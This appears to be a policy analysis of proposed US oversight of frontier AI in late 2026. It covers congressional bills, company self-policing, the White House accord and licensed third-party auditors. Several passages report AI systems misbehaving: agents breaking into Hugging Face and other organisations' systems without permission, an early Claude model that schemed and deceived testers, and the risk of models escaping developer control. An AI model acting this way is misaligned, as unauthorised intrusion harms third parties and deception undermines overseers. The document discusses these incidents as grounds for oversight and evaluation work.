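Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and will take control in January. Unfinished bills lapse when the old Congress ends on 3 January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce H.R. 9363 and the FRONTIER Act unless they pass within weeks. In September, Obernolte still hoped for a House vote in December on a package of AI bills, none of which had yet reached the floor. Senator Adam Schiff, a California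 Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act a month before the deadline, presumably with the next Congress in mind (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Sen. Schiff Introduces Major AI Safety Package*, 2026).

A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republican votes. 80,000 Hours thinks that is probably achievable for an AI bill, because the issue divides the parties less than most and several Republican senators already want action. Overriding a presidential veto would be much harder, because it takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor so far, and Trump has called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

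The US centre is more likely to get extra funding than new powers. Congress could put the money into the annual defence bill or a bill that keeps the government running, both of which are hard for a president to veto. At first, then, the centre will probably have a bigger budget but still no power to compel anyone.

### Amodei's outline

On 30 November Amodei published the most detailed proposal yet from the head of a leading AI company. He warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). He wants a law that requires developers to assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Evaluators would work inside the companies with "employee-like access".

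His other two principles concern speed. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* notes that he still opposes a pause. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, replied that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

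Amodei runs a company that the agency would regulate. That doesn't make his argument wrong, and the rules he is asking for would slow his own business. Anthropic says it has already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. But a chief executive can support regulation while his company pushes for rules that suit it. Critics of such proposals warn of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the regulator that oversees it.

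Anthropic's own draft bill gives some reason for suspicion. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, the government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

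Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. He has a point, since in 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models without first persuading a judge. Amodei's essay, published about six weeks after the draft leaked, goes further than the draft. Anthropic's lobbying in 2027 will be better evidence of its position than either document.

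### Where the agency should sit

The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency within the Commerce Department. NIST is good at measurement but has little experience of giving orders. The FRONTIER Act would address this by creating an under secretary for AI security. NIST's head is already an under secretary, so AI security would rank equally with NIST instead of beneath it. H.R. 9363 goes less far and calls for a study of whether to move the centre elsewhere in the department or make it a separate agency within the department.

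Some members of the House science committee have considered taking it out of Commerce altogether. Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with holding back a profitable product. By May 2026, for example, it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, Lau and colleagues report, and members of both parties have criticised how the administration policed such sales. The alternatives are the Energy Department, which has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and the State and Defense departments.

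The AI Kill Switch Act, a rival bill from the California Democrat Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give shutdown powers to the Department of Homeland Security. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and defying an emergency order could cost them $20 million a day. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. It might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill appeared, because that breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

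If Congress passed both this bill and the FRONTIER Act, two departments could each have the power to halt the same model. Committee jurisdiction probably contributes to the disagreement. The three House bills went to three different committees, and some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special panel on AI that would take work away from them.

Every Cabinet secretary answers to the president, so moving the centre to another department would not free it from politics. The stronger argument for taking it out of NIST is that its head would gain rank and, if Congress agreed, legal powers. This could be done within Commerce, with much less disruption than a move to another department.

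### Hiring people who could earn more elsewhere

A bigger budget would only partly solve the hiring problem. Ordinary federal pay tops out at around $200,000 a year whatever the agency's budget, and AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that. The president's science adviser suggested short tours of duty, which would bring in people who can afford a year or two of lower pay, but many of them would then go back to the companies they had been testing.

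Congress solved a similar problem by letting several bank regulators set their own pay scales. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework from Representative Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, that borrows more directly from banking. AI companies would need a public charter, and the fees they pay would fund a new authority. An agency funded by fees does not depend on Congress for its annual budget, but its income depends on the industry it supervises.

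Private auditors can pay market salaries, which may be one reason the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts rely on them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) questions whether private auditors are necessary. It argues that, with only about five frontier companies, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a new auditing profession from scratch. Placing ten evaluators in each company would take 50 people, which is about as many as the US centre can now afford in total, but few for a government that considered the job important.

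The same analysis warns that a legal check on new releases works only to the extent that the centre has the staff and tools to keep up with them. An agency that can block a model but can't test it properly must either take the developer's word or delay a model it doesn't understand.

### Whether to write a weak body into law

According to Transformer, the US centre's main problem is that nobody in the government or the companies has to listen to it. H.R. 9363 would not change that. Charlie Bullock, the legal scholar who criticised the June draft, told Transformer that with the extra money the centre could do roughly what it does now "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

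The bill would still protect the centre from closure and help it recruit, because people are more likely to leave a good job for an office that will still exist in three years. The study of the centre's location and powers would also give the next Congress something to build on. But the law would offer only limited protection from political interference. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new head after four days, and none of the provisions Transformer reports would clearly have prevented that. An institute can also gain influence without a statute. The UK institute has no legal powers over companies either, yet it appears to have more influence within its own government, where its chief technology officer has also served as the prime minister's AI adviser.

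Passing a weak law first could also make a stronger one less likely. Hashim worried that Anthropic's draft would do this by closing off tougher regulation while Congress was unusually willing to act. The risk is smaller with H.R. 9363, because it takes no powers away from anyone and a later law could add to it. But members of Congress could vote for it, tell voters they had dealt with AI, and leave the centre unable to make a company hand over a model.

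## The case against a new agency

Some people would prefer that Congress never give the US centre power over AI companies, for different reasons. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan want society to get better at withstanding harm from AI, wherever it comes from. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI czar until March 2026, expects the largest AI companies to take control of any agency Congress creates. Trump says the companies should police themselves.

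People often combine the claim that Anthropic would bend a regulator to its own purposes with the claim that Anthropic should regulate itself. The two are hard to reconcile, because anyone who believes the first has little reason to accept the second.

### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that people can keep control of AI as they do of other tools, and that its largest effects will take decades to arrive. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the term doesn't mean minor. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new work, illustrates the delay in AI's effects with law firms. After one company builds a better language model, another turns it into a legal research tool, and then somebody still has to persuade the firms to use it.

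Existing regulators already oversee the later stages, so some cases don't need an AI agency. A lawyer who files citations that an AI invented answers to the same court as one who made them up unaided. The maker of an AI tool for reading medical scans needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration, as makers of other diagnostic devices do.

Slow adoption by organizations such as law firms doesn't stop criminals from using AI. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), and rely instead on resilience to deal with deliberate misuse. Bengio and colleagues define resilience as society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms.

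Cybersecurity is the main precedent. When malicious programs began spreading across the internet and doing billions of dollars of damage, companies successfully defended against them by paying people to report flaws, improving their browsers and getting better at distributing fixes, rather than by restricting access to computers. Automated tools for finding flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

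The same reasoning applies to biology. Someone who gets a recipe from a chatbot still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so a government can tighten screening of synthetic DNA orders. That helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous models out of most people's hands. Nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable for nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that widely available models trail the most capable ones by a few months at most. A single breakthrough that makes training much cheaper could defeat a defence that relies mainly on restricting a few companies.

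### What Kapoor and Narayanan actually oppose

These objections leave room for some new public bodies. Kapoor and Narayanan object to "extraordinary" interventions. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it restricts something before there is evidence of harm, burdens people other than the wrongdoer, or bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency powers or executive orders. A licensing scheme that lets officials decide which models a company may release has at least the first two features.

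They put voluntary pre-release testing low on the scale and consider export controls on chips a modest measure. They also support transparency and auditing requirements and legal protection for safety researchers. Someone who agrees with them on every point could still vote for some of the milder provisions pending in Congress.

In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, called institutions a source of stability but said they need serious reform, and saw a role for both new and old ones. If slow clinical trials would hold up AI-designed drugs, for example, they want to know whether the trials could be faster. They place themselves between a camp that expects superintelligence to sweep aside every institution in its way and one that treats today's institutions as fixed and wants technology to fit around them.

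Resilience also requires a lot from government. Kapoor and Narayanan's own list includes legislation, funding, coordination between agencies, early warning systems and a hub that gets information quickly to the people who need it. Someone has to run the early warning systems, and a new agency could do that without licensing models. The UK institute already does related work. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes the institute's resilience programme, which studies how people use AI in practice and looks at risks such as autonomous agents destabilising financial markets.

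How well resilience works is much less certain. Bengio and colleagues call current efforts "uneven and largely untested". Kapoor and Narayanan say governments neglect resilience because it requires many agencies to work together, which the US federal government is not known for doing well. This is also a problem for their proposal. If a dangerous capability will be widely available within a few months, the government may not have time to improve its coordination. Delaying a release would not stop the capability from spreading, but a hospital could use a three-month delay to fix a lot of vulnerable software. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this advantage of early testing.

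The view also depends on people keeping control of AI. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the original essay, lists four kinds of resilience measure, one of which assumes that AI remains under human control. The other three could help under a range of futures.

How soon AI will automate AI research is therefore an important point of disagreement. Kapoor and colleagues ran their first tests of leading AI agents on open-ended research and reported that expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models. Fist and Khan, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, were more inclined to prepare for rapid change. They found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but were unsure how much this automation would speed up AI progress or how dangerous it would be.

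### How far existing law reaches

The US government already has some power over frontier models. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) surveyed it in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo written while President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was still in force. The memo's short answer is that the government would need a new law to track and license AI chips, the creation of frontier models and their release.

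Its long answer is that officials could do parts of the job. The most promising powers come from the Defense Production Act, export controls, emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding and consumer protection law. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Biden's order used it to make AI companies report on their training, security and safety test results. The government had mostly used this power for one-off surveys of an industry, and it last surveyed the AI sector in 1994.

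Powers like these can disappear quickly. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The Act also needs periodic renewal, and when the memo appeared, it was due to expire in September 2025.

Export controls proved stronger than they looked. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against two Anthropic models formally covered only access by foreign nationals, but Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) recounts that the company could not check its users' citizenship and had to block everyone. Anthropic says it had about 90 minutes' warning and no details of the problem.

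So the United States can already stop a model, but it has no agency whose job is to work out when it should. The June order looks a lot like the kind of unilateral action Kapoor and Narayanan want to avoid. Such an order would probably not work on a model that anyone can download. According to the LawAI memo, export controls generally do not cover software that its maker has published without restrictions.

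Regulators of particular industries see AI when a bank, hospital or carmaker uses it, but they rarely see a model in training. No medical or banking regulator had reason to watch the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* suggests that US state laws may be poorly equipped for such events. European law does better, but its reporting duty also has important limits. As further examples of the risk of underreporting, the article cites a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of software packages, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

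Courts can address some harms that regulators miss, because people harmed by an AI system can sue. But even people who favour this approach want to change the law. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends strict liability for some AI harms, so that a company would have to pay even if it had been careful. It also recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI and larger punitive damages to deal with catastrophes that no insurer could cover. These changes might make companies more careful, but people could still sue only after the harm had happened.

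### Capture and delay

Sacks argues that a new agency would make matters worse, whether or not existing law is adequate. In August 2026 he attacked a proposal for a "FINRA for AI", named after the industry-funded body that supervises American stockbrokers. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He said models would be held up waiting for tests, China would overtake the United States, and the result would be "pure regulatory capture".

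Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, explains how regulatory capture might happen. Audits have a fixed cost, so a $10 million audit would take 0.05% of annual revenue from a company that earns $20 billion but 20% from a startup that earns $50 million. Liability instead grows with what a product does, so the largest companies would prefer audits. The column also predicts that the experts advising a new agency would come from nonprofits with the same donors as the movement for regulation, some of whom have invested in Anthropic.

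Its historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new trunk carrier, or major airline, in 40 years. This is a good warning, but mainly about agencies with similar powers. The board controlled routes and fares, so its ordinary work involved limiting competition. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it kept safety regulation. An AI agency that licensed every release would have more opportunity to protect the big companies than one that tested models and investigated accidents, because a company without a licence can't compete.

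Duties that apply only to frontier developers would also spare most startups. The cost would fall on the next challenger just as it became able to compete with the leaders. This problem is real but smaller than the one Townhall describes, and a legislature could reduce it by paying for the tests.

The behaviour of the big companies only partly fits the theory. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk told Trump their concerns about a plan for an industry-funded regulator and succeeded in stalling it. If regulation simply favoured large technology companies, they should have welcomed the plan. Sacks could reply that it would favour Anthropic and OpenAI in particular, at Meta's expense. He may be right, but that would mean companies lobby both for and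 against regulators according to their interests, and so far the lobbying against has had more success in Washington.

An industry can also gain influence over a government that has no AI regulator. In May 2026 Sacks made a last-minute call and persuaded Trump to scrap an executive order that would have put models through an extended government review. Officials had spent months on the order, and Hindustan Times reports that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, were caught off guard. Trump later signed a slimmed-down version.

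Sacks had his own conflicts of interest. While he was AI czar, he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to KIOS's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). A government ethics expert called the waivers that allowed this a sham. Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars in holdings at a cost to himself, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the arrangement.

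His investments don't make his argument about capture wrong. If anything, they support it, because they suggest how easily private interests get close to public decisions. But the risk of capture is a reason to design an agency carefully, with published decisions and a right of appeal to the courts, rather than to leave the decisions to whoever most recently advised the president.

The complaint about delay is strongest against mandatory approval. Sacks points out that drug and aviation regulators can take years to review a new product, and several generations of AI models would appear in that time. An agency that could halt a model but did not have to approve each one would cause much less delay. Freedom Bunker notes that before the election, senators from both parties were negotiating a power to block unsafe models, with companies able to challenge the blocks in federal court.

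After the Democrats won, Sacks also objected that a federal AI department would hold back models until companies dealt with its complaints about "misinformation". An agency with a vague remit over harmful content could do that. A remit limited to dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would leave it much less room to do so. The British government has already told the UK institute not to focus on freedom of speech.

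### Companies policing themselves

Sacks has also made a good case for self-policing. In a 13 September post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to go ahead and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them. He wrote that they led the field and needed nobody's permission. He also argued that they had selfish reasons to be careful, because a company could face huge legal claims if its product enabled a serious cyberattack, and customers avoid models that behave unpredictably.

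Several companies already had written safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first well-known one in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. A typical framework names dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and commits the company to testing for them and adding stronger safeguards if a model reaches a set level. In Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, Andrew Maynard calls the companies surprisingly diligent in mapping the risks of their technology, but he is concerned about how they choose which ones to prioritise.

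A company that writes its own framework can also change it. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. This is understandable for a business, but the least careful company could then lower the standard for everyone else.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI) gave self-policing a more formal structure. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang. The companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits.

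| Layer | Who is responsible | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | The company | Monitor models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from hacking other systems |
| Internal checks | A team within the company | Make sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems |
| External checks | An independent auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
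| Board oversight | An independent committee of directors | Receive reports from the other three and make sure someone fixes any problems |

Large companies check their accounts in much the same way, but American law requires audits of listed companies, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can punish them for false accounts. The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

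The accord also leaves the details to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The auditors report to the company's own board, and none of the four layers involves telling the government or the public what they found. A board that received an alarming report could keep it secret without breaking the accord.

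The signatories did accept that it may make sense to turn the measures into law, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes the text. If they keep their promises, such a law would require little more of them, and it would also bind companies that never signed.

The recent record gives some support to both sides. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents of their own. The companies deserve some credit for disclosing these incidents, but each one involved a failure in the sort of controls that the accord relies on. *Radical Optionality* finds some merit in the argument that competition rewards safety, but warns that delaying government action also has risks.

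### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, five days after the accord. It is a task force of senior officials who already have other jobs, although he had said he would model it on the Space Force, a branch of the military. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

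If the Force's 120 days began with the announcement, its report is due around 1 February 2027. The charter also calls for a review of how the government learns about breaches, hacks and other AI incidents, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The Force will recommend ways to improve the federal response "under existing authorities". That limit excludes many possible reforms, because the LawAI memo found that existing authorities are not enough for a full system of oversight.

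The Force's other job is to keep the United States ahead. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) quotes Clayton arguing that being first would make the country better able to deal with the risks. He may be right about risks from foreign adversaries. But being first does little to stop an American company from losing control of its own model, and hurrying could make that more likely.

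The Force will also hear from consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Yet it could be open to industry influence even without any power to regulate. Kupor used to be a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest American venture capital firms, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. That proves nothing about his advice, and his current job could be useful to a government that struggles to hire AI experts. But the Force reports to the president and his chief of staff, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whose advice prevailed.

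### Slowing down together

Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down, but in the same post he accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law so they could "form a cartel". A company can legally slow down by itself, but it may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Competitors can reduce that risk by agreeing to slow down together, but such an agreement may break antitrust law.

Five days after the post, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company. According to AP, they claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The suit may fail, since public statements are not necessarily an agreement, but it gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing a slowdown with each other. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said that safety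 work need not wait for one.

Under the accord, the companies will meet regularly to set safety standards. Comparing ways to test a model is probably much safer legally than agreeing when to release one. Self-policing is therefore weakest at limiting how fast companies build more powerful systems, which is where competition does the most damage.

The Defense Production Act may offer a way around the problem. According to the LawAI memo, the president can approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and companies acting under one have a defence against antitrust suits. Such an agreement could even set a pace for increasing the size of training runs. But the companies would need the president's approval first, and someone in government would have to check that they kept to the agreed pace.

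## The case for independent evaluators outside government

Some of the people best placed to check on AI companies work for neither the companies nor a government. METR, a Californian nonprofit, has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Supporters argue that such groups can recruit faster than a ministry, outlast a change of government and publish findings that officials would rather keep quiet. Two bills before Congress would require the largest AI companies to hire government-licensed private auditors.

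A private evaluator needs funding and access to AI companies, and it often has to get at least one of these from people with a stake in the result. Most objections to private evaluators begin with this conflict of interest.

### Who does the work and who pays for it

METR studies AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Besides its leaders, it lists seven operations staff and 25 technical staff, about a quarter as many technical people as the UK institute has. Its funding comes from donations by foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, staff of the trading firm Jane Street and the UK institute, plus a small contract with the EU AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies and turns down gifts from people who work at frontier companies. It does accept extensive free use of the companies' models, which it needs for its tests.

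Apollo Research, a model evaluator founded in London, focuses on whether models deceive people. In 2025 it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised the company not to release it, because the model schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic released a later version and published Apollo's advice with it, though nothing obliged the company to do either.

Other research groups have looser rules about money. Epoch AI's *Support us* says that Epoch, which studies trends in AI, gets most of its income from grants and donations but also takes money from large AI companies such as Google.

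The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) promotes auditing. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026 on the principle that AI companies shouldn't grade their own homework, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). It had raised $7.5 million toward a goal of $13 million, which would cover 14 staff for two years, according to AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*. The Decoder reports that some of the money came from AI company employees who, in Brundage's words, "know where the bodies are buried". METR would have refused those gifts. Employees who fund a watchdog probably want more accountability, but outsiders can't easily rule out other motives.

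AVERI is a think tank that works on how auditors should operate. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage defines an audit as checking whether a company's safety and security claims are true, and judging its systems and practices against relevant standards. AVERI also wants auditors to examine the whole company instead of one model at a time, a case discussed in *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026). A model that behaves well in a test can still do harm if thieves can copy it or staff let it run unsupervised on the company's own computers. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, AVERI's proposed scale of assurance runs from limited to very high, and an auditor needs deeper access to reach each higher level.

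The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also campaigns on AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade the leading companies. In July 2025, Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to prevent existential harm. Much of the institute's money came from a single gift of cryptocurrency by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. The institute can publish a bad grade without anyone's permission, but its experts work mainly from public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, so they may miss problems that a company hides well.

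Incident databases have a similar weakness. The AI Incident Database, also a nonprofit project, has collected more than a thousand cases of harm or near harm, mostly from news reports, so it can record only what somebody has made public. Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 break-in five days before OpenAI said its agent was responsible, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If the agent had broken into a company that preferred to keep quiet, the public might have learned of the break-in much later.

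Policy institutes mostly study laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares state laws with the Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft that the FRONTIER Act came from.

Campaign groups try to change the laws. In June, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Representative Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws, according to ArcaMax. The bill she introduced the next month overrode fewer state laws, though other critics had also pressed her on this. ARI then objected, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. The bill does let anyone report a serious safety incident confidentially, but a company can break its own safety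 rules for months before an incident happens.

Together these groups can test models, inform the public and look for future risks. None of them can set a rule or enforce one.

### What they can do that governments can't

Nonprofits can pay more than the US government. AVERI's target works out at about $460,000 per person per year, including overheads, which is more than twice the usual ceiling on federal pay. Nonprofits may have to pay more to get the staff they need. Barnes explains in *Quick takes* that companies' arguments for the safety of their models are becoming more complex and depend on training details. To judge those arguments, METR needs people who might otherwise work at the companies, so it has to compete with them for staff.

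This advantage exists mainly in the United States. The UK institute has hired far more technical people than METR, so a government that wants to recruit them can.

The argument about changes of government is stronger. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website describing the US centre's testing agreements with three companies, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, Transformer reports. A president cannot dismiss METR's director, as the White House dismissed the centre's new head, or take down METR's website. But a president could ask the companies to withhold new models from METR, as the White House did with the UK institute.

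An evaluator's freedom to publish depends on the terms of its access. When METR tested GPT-4 and an early Claude model, it had signed confidentiality agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* asks readers not to describe that work as an audit, because the testers lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation and nobody had formally agreed that the results would affect the models' release.

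The terms have improved since then. METR's *Why donate?* describes a pilot report on the risk of AI agents going rogue inside the companies that build them, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. Outside researchers have also examined how one company monitors its own agents and published the weaknesses they found, though both projects still required the companies' consent.

Outside testing can also create risks. Lau and colleagues report that Anthropic's models hacked three companies after a "misunderstanding" with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. With more evaluators, more people could make that sort of mistake, so evaluators would need security rules as well as access.

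### How licensed auditors would work

The nonprofit Fathom developed the idea of licensing private auditors as independent verification organisations. It argues that no fixed set of rules can keep up with AI, but that competing auditors can keep improving their methods (Fathom, 2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) similarly calls private organisations "inherently more agile than a federal regulator".

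The July version of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes how independent evaluation would work and provides for two kinds of audit.

| | Compliance audit | Assessment by a licensed auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hire the auditor | Developers with over $50m in revenue and at least $1bn in AI spending over three years | Developers with over $5bn in revenue and at least $10bn in AI spending over three years |
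| Who can do it | A qualified third party with no financial interest in the developer | An independent verification organisation |
| Question | Does the company follow its own safety framework? | Are its framework, management, monitoring and fixes good enough? |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |

An under secretary of commerce would license the auditors. Each applicant would have to submit a plan describing its tests, methods and staff qualifications, and show that it was independent of the AI industry. The developer would then choose and hire one of the licensed firms.

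The auditor could request access to documents, staff and systems, including those for models that the developer only uses internally. A developer that refused could be fined up to $1 million a day. The developer could impose reasonable security rules, but the auditor would have to report any serious limits on what it could see. This is a big improvement on METR's position, because access would no longer depend on the developer's consent.

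If the auditor finds that a company's safeguards against biological weapons are too weak, it sends its report, with recommended fixes, to the government and the company at the same time. The company has 14 days to describe in writing what it has done or plans to do. The auditor then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of getting the report, the company must send the government a response that includes the auditor's opinion, and publish a summary and an edited copy of the report. It can remove trade secrets and details of its safeguards, but the government can see the full version.

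But the company doesn't have to fix anything. It could reply that it disagreed and would do nothing, and it would still have met all of these deadlines, even if the auditor called the reply inadequate. The fines cover failing to hire an auditor, refusing access and not filing the responses. Transformer found the same gap in the June draft, which would have required companies to have a licensed auditor but not to follow its recommendations. The under secretary might be able to narrow the gap, because the bill calls for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but that phrase may apply only to the auditors.

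Under the bill, an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. For less urgent problems, the auditor could refer legal violations to prosecutors, but officials would have little power to make a company address the underlying weakness. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to act earlier.

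Publicity would still put some pressure on a company. A bank might hesitate to use a model for customer service if an auditor had just found its safeguards inadequate, and state attorneys general could sign up to receive the auditors' reports.

The auditor would also have to make an unusual judgment. The bill treats a company's precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If that means comparing averages, a model with $100 billion in expected benefits would pass even if it had a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $50 billion. An accountant checks figures against accounting standards, but an AI auditor would have fewer standards to rely on and would be making something close to a political decision about whether the benefits are worth the risk. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that the third-party audits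 in a federal framework proposed by OpenAI relied on methods that do not exist yet.

The assessments would also be slow to start. If Congress passed the July text in June 2027, the licensing rules would be due that December. Even if an auditor got its licence immediately, companies would have until December 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until mid-2029. According to Lau and colleagues, the revised bill would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. This is one area where a report in 2029 could come too late.

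Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. The companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that both large AI developers and safety advocates already support third-party auditing. Their support makes it one of the easier ideas to pass. The developers may like it partly because they could choose their auditor and ignore its advice.

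### Choosing and paying your own auditor

Credit-rating agencies had this conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that bundled mortgages into securities chose and paid the agency that rated them, so a strict agency risked losing work to a more generous one. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Financial rules also guaranteed demand for ratings by limiting many investors to highly rated securities. Investors found it hard to sue the agencies because courts often treated ratings as opinions.

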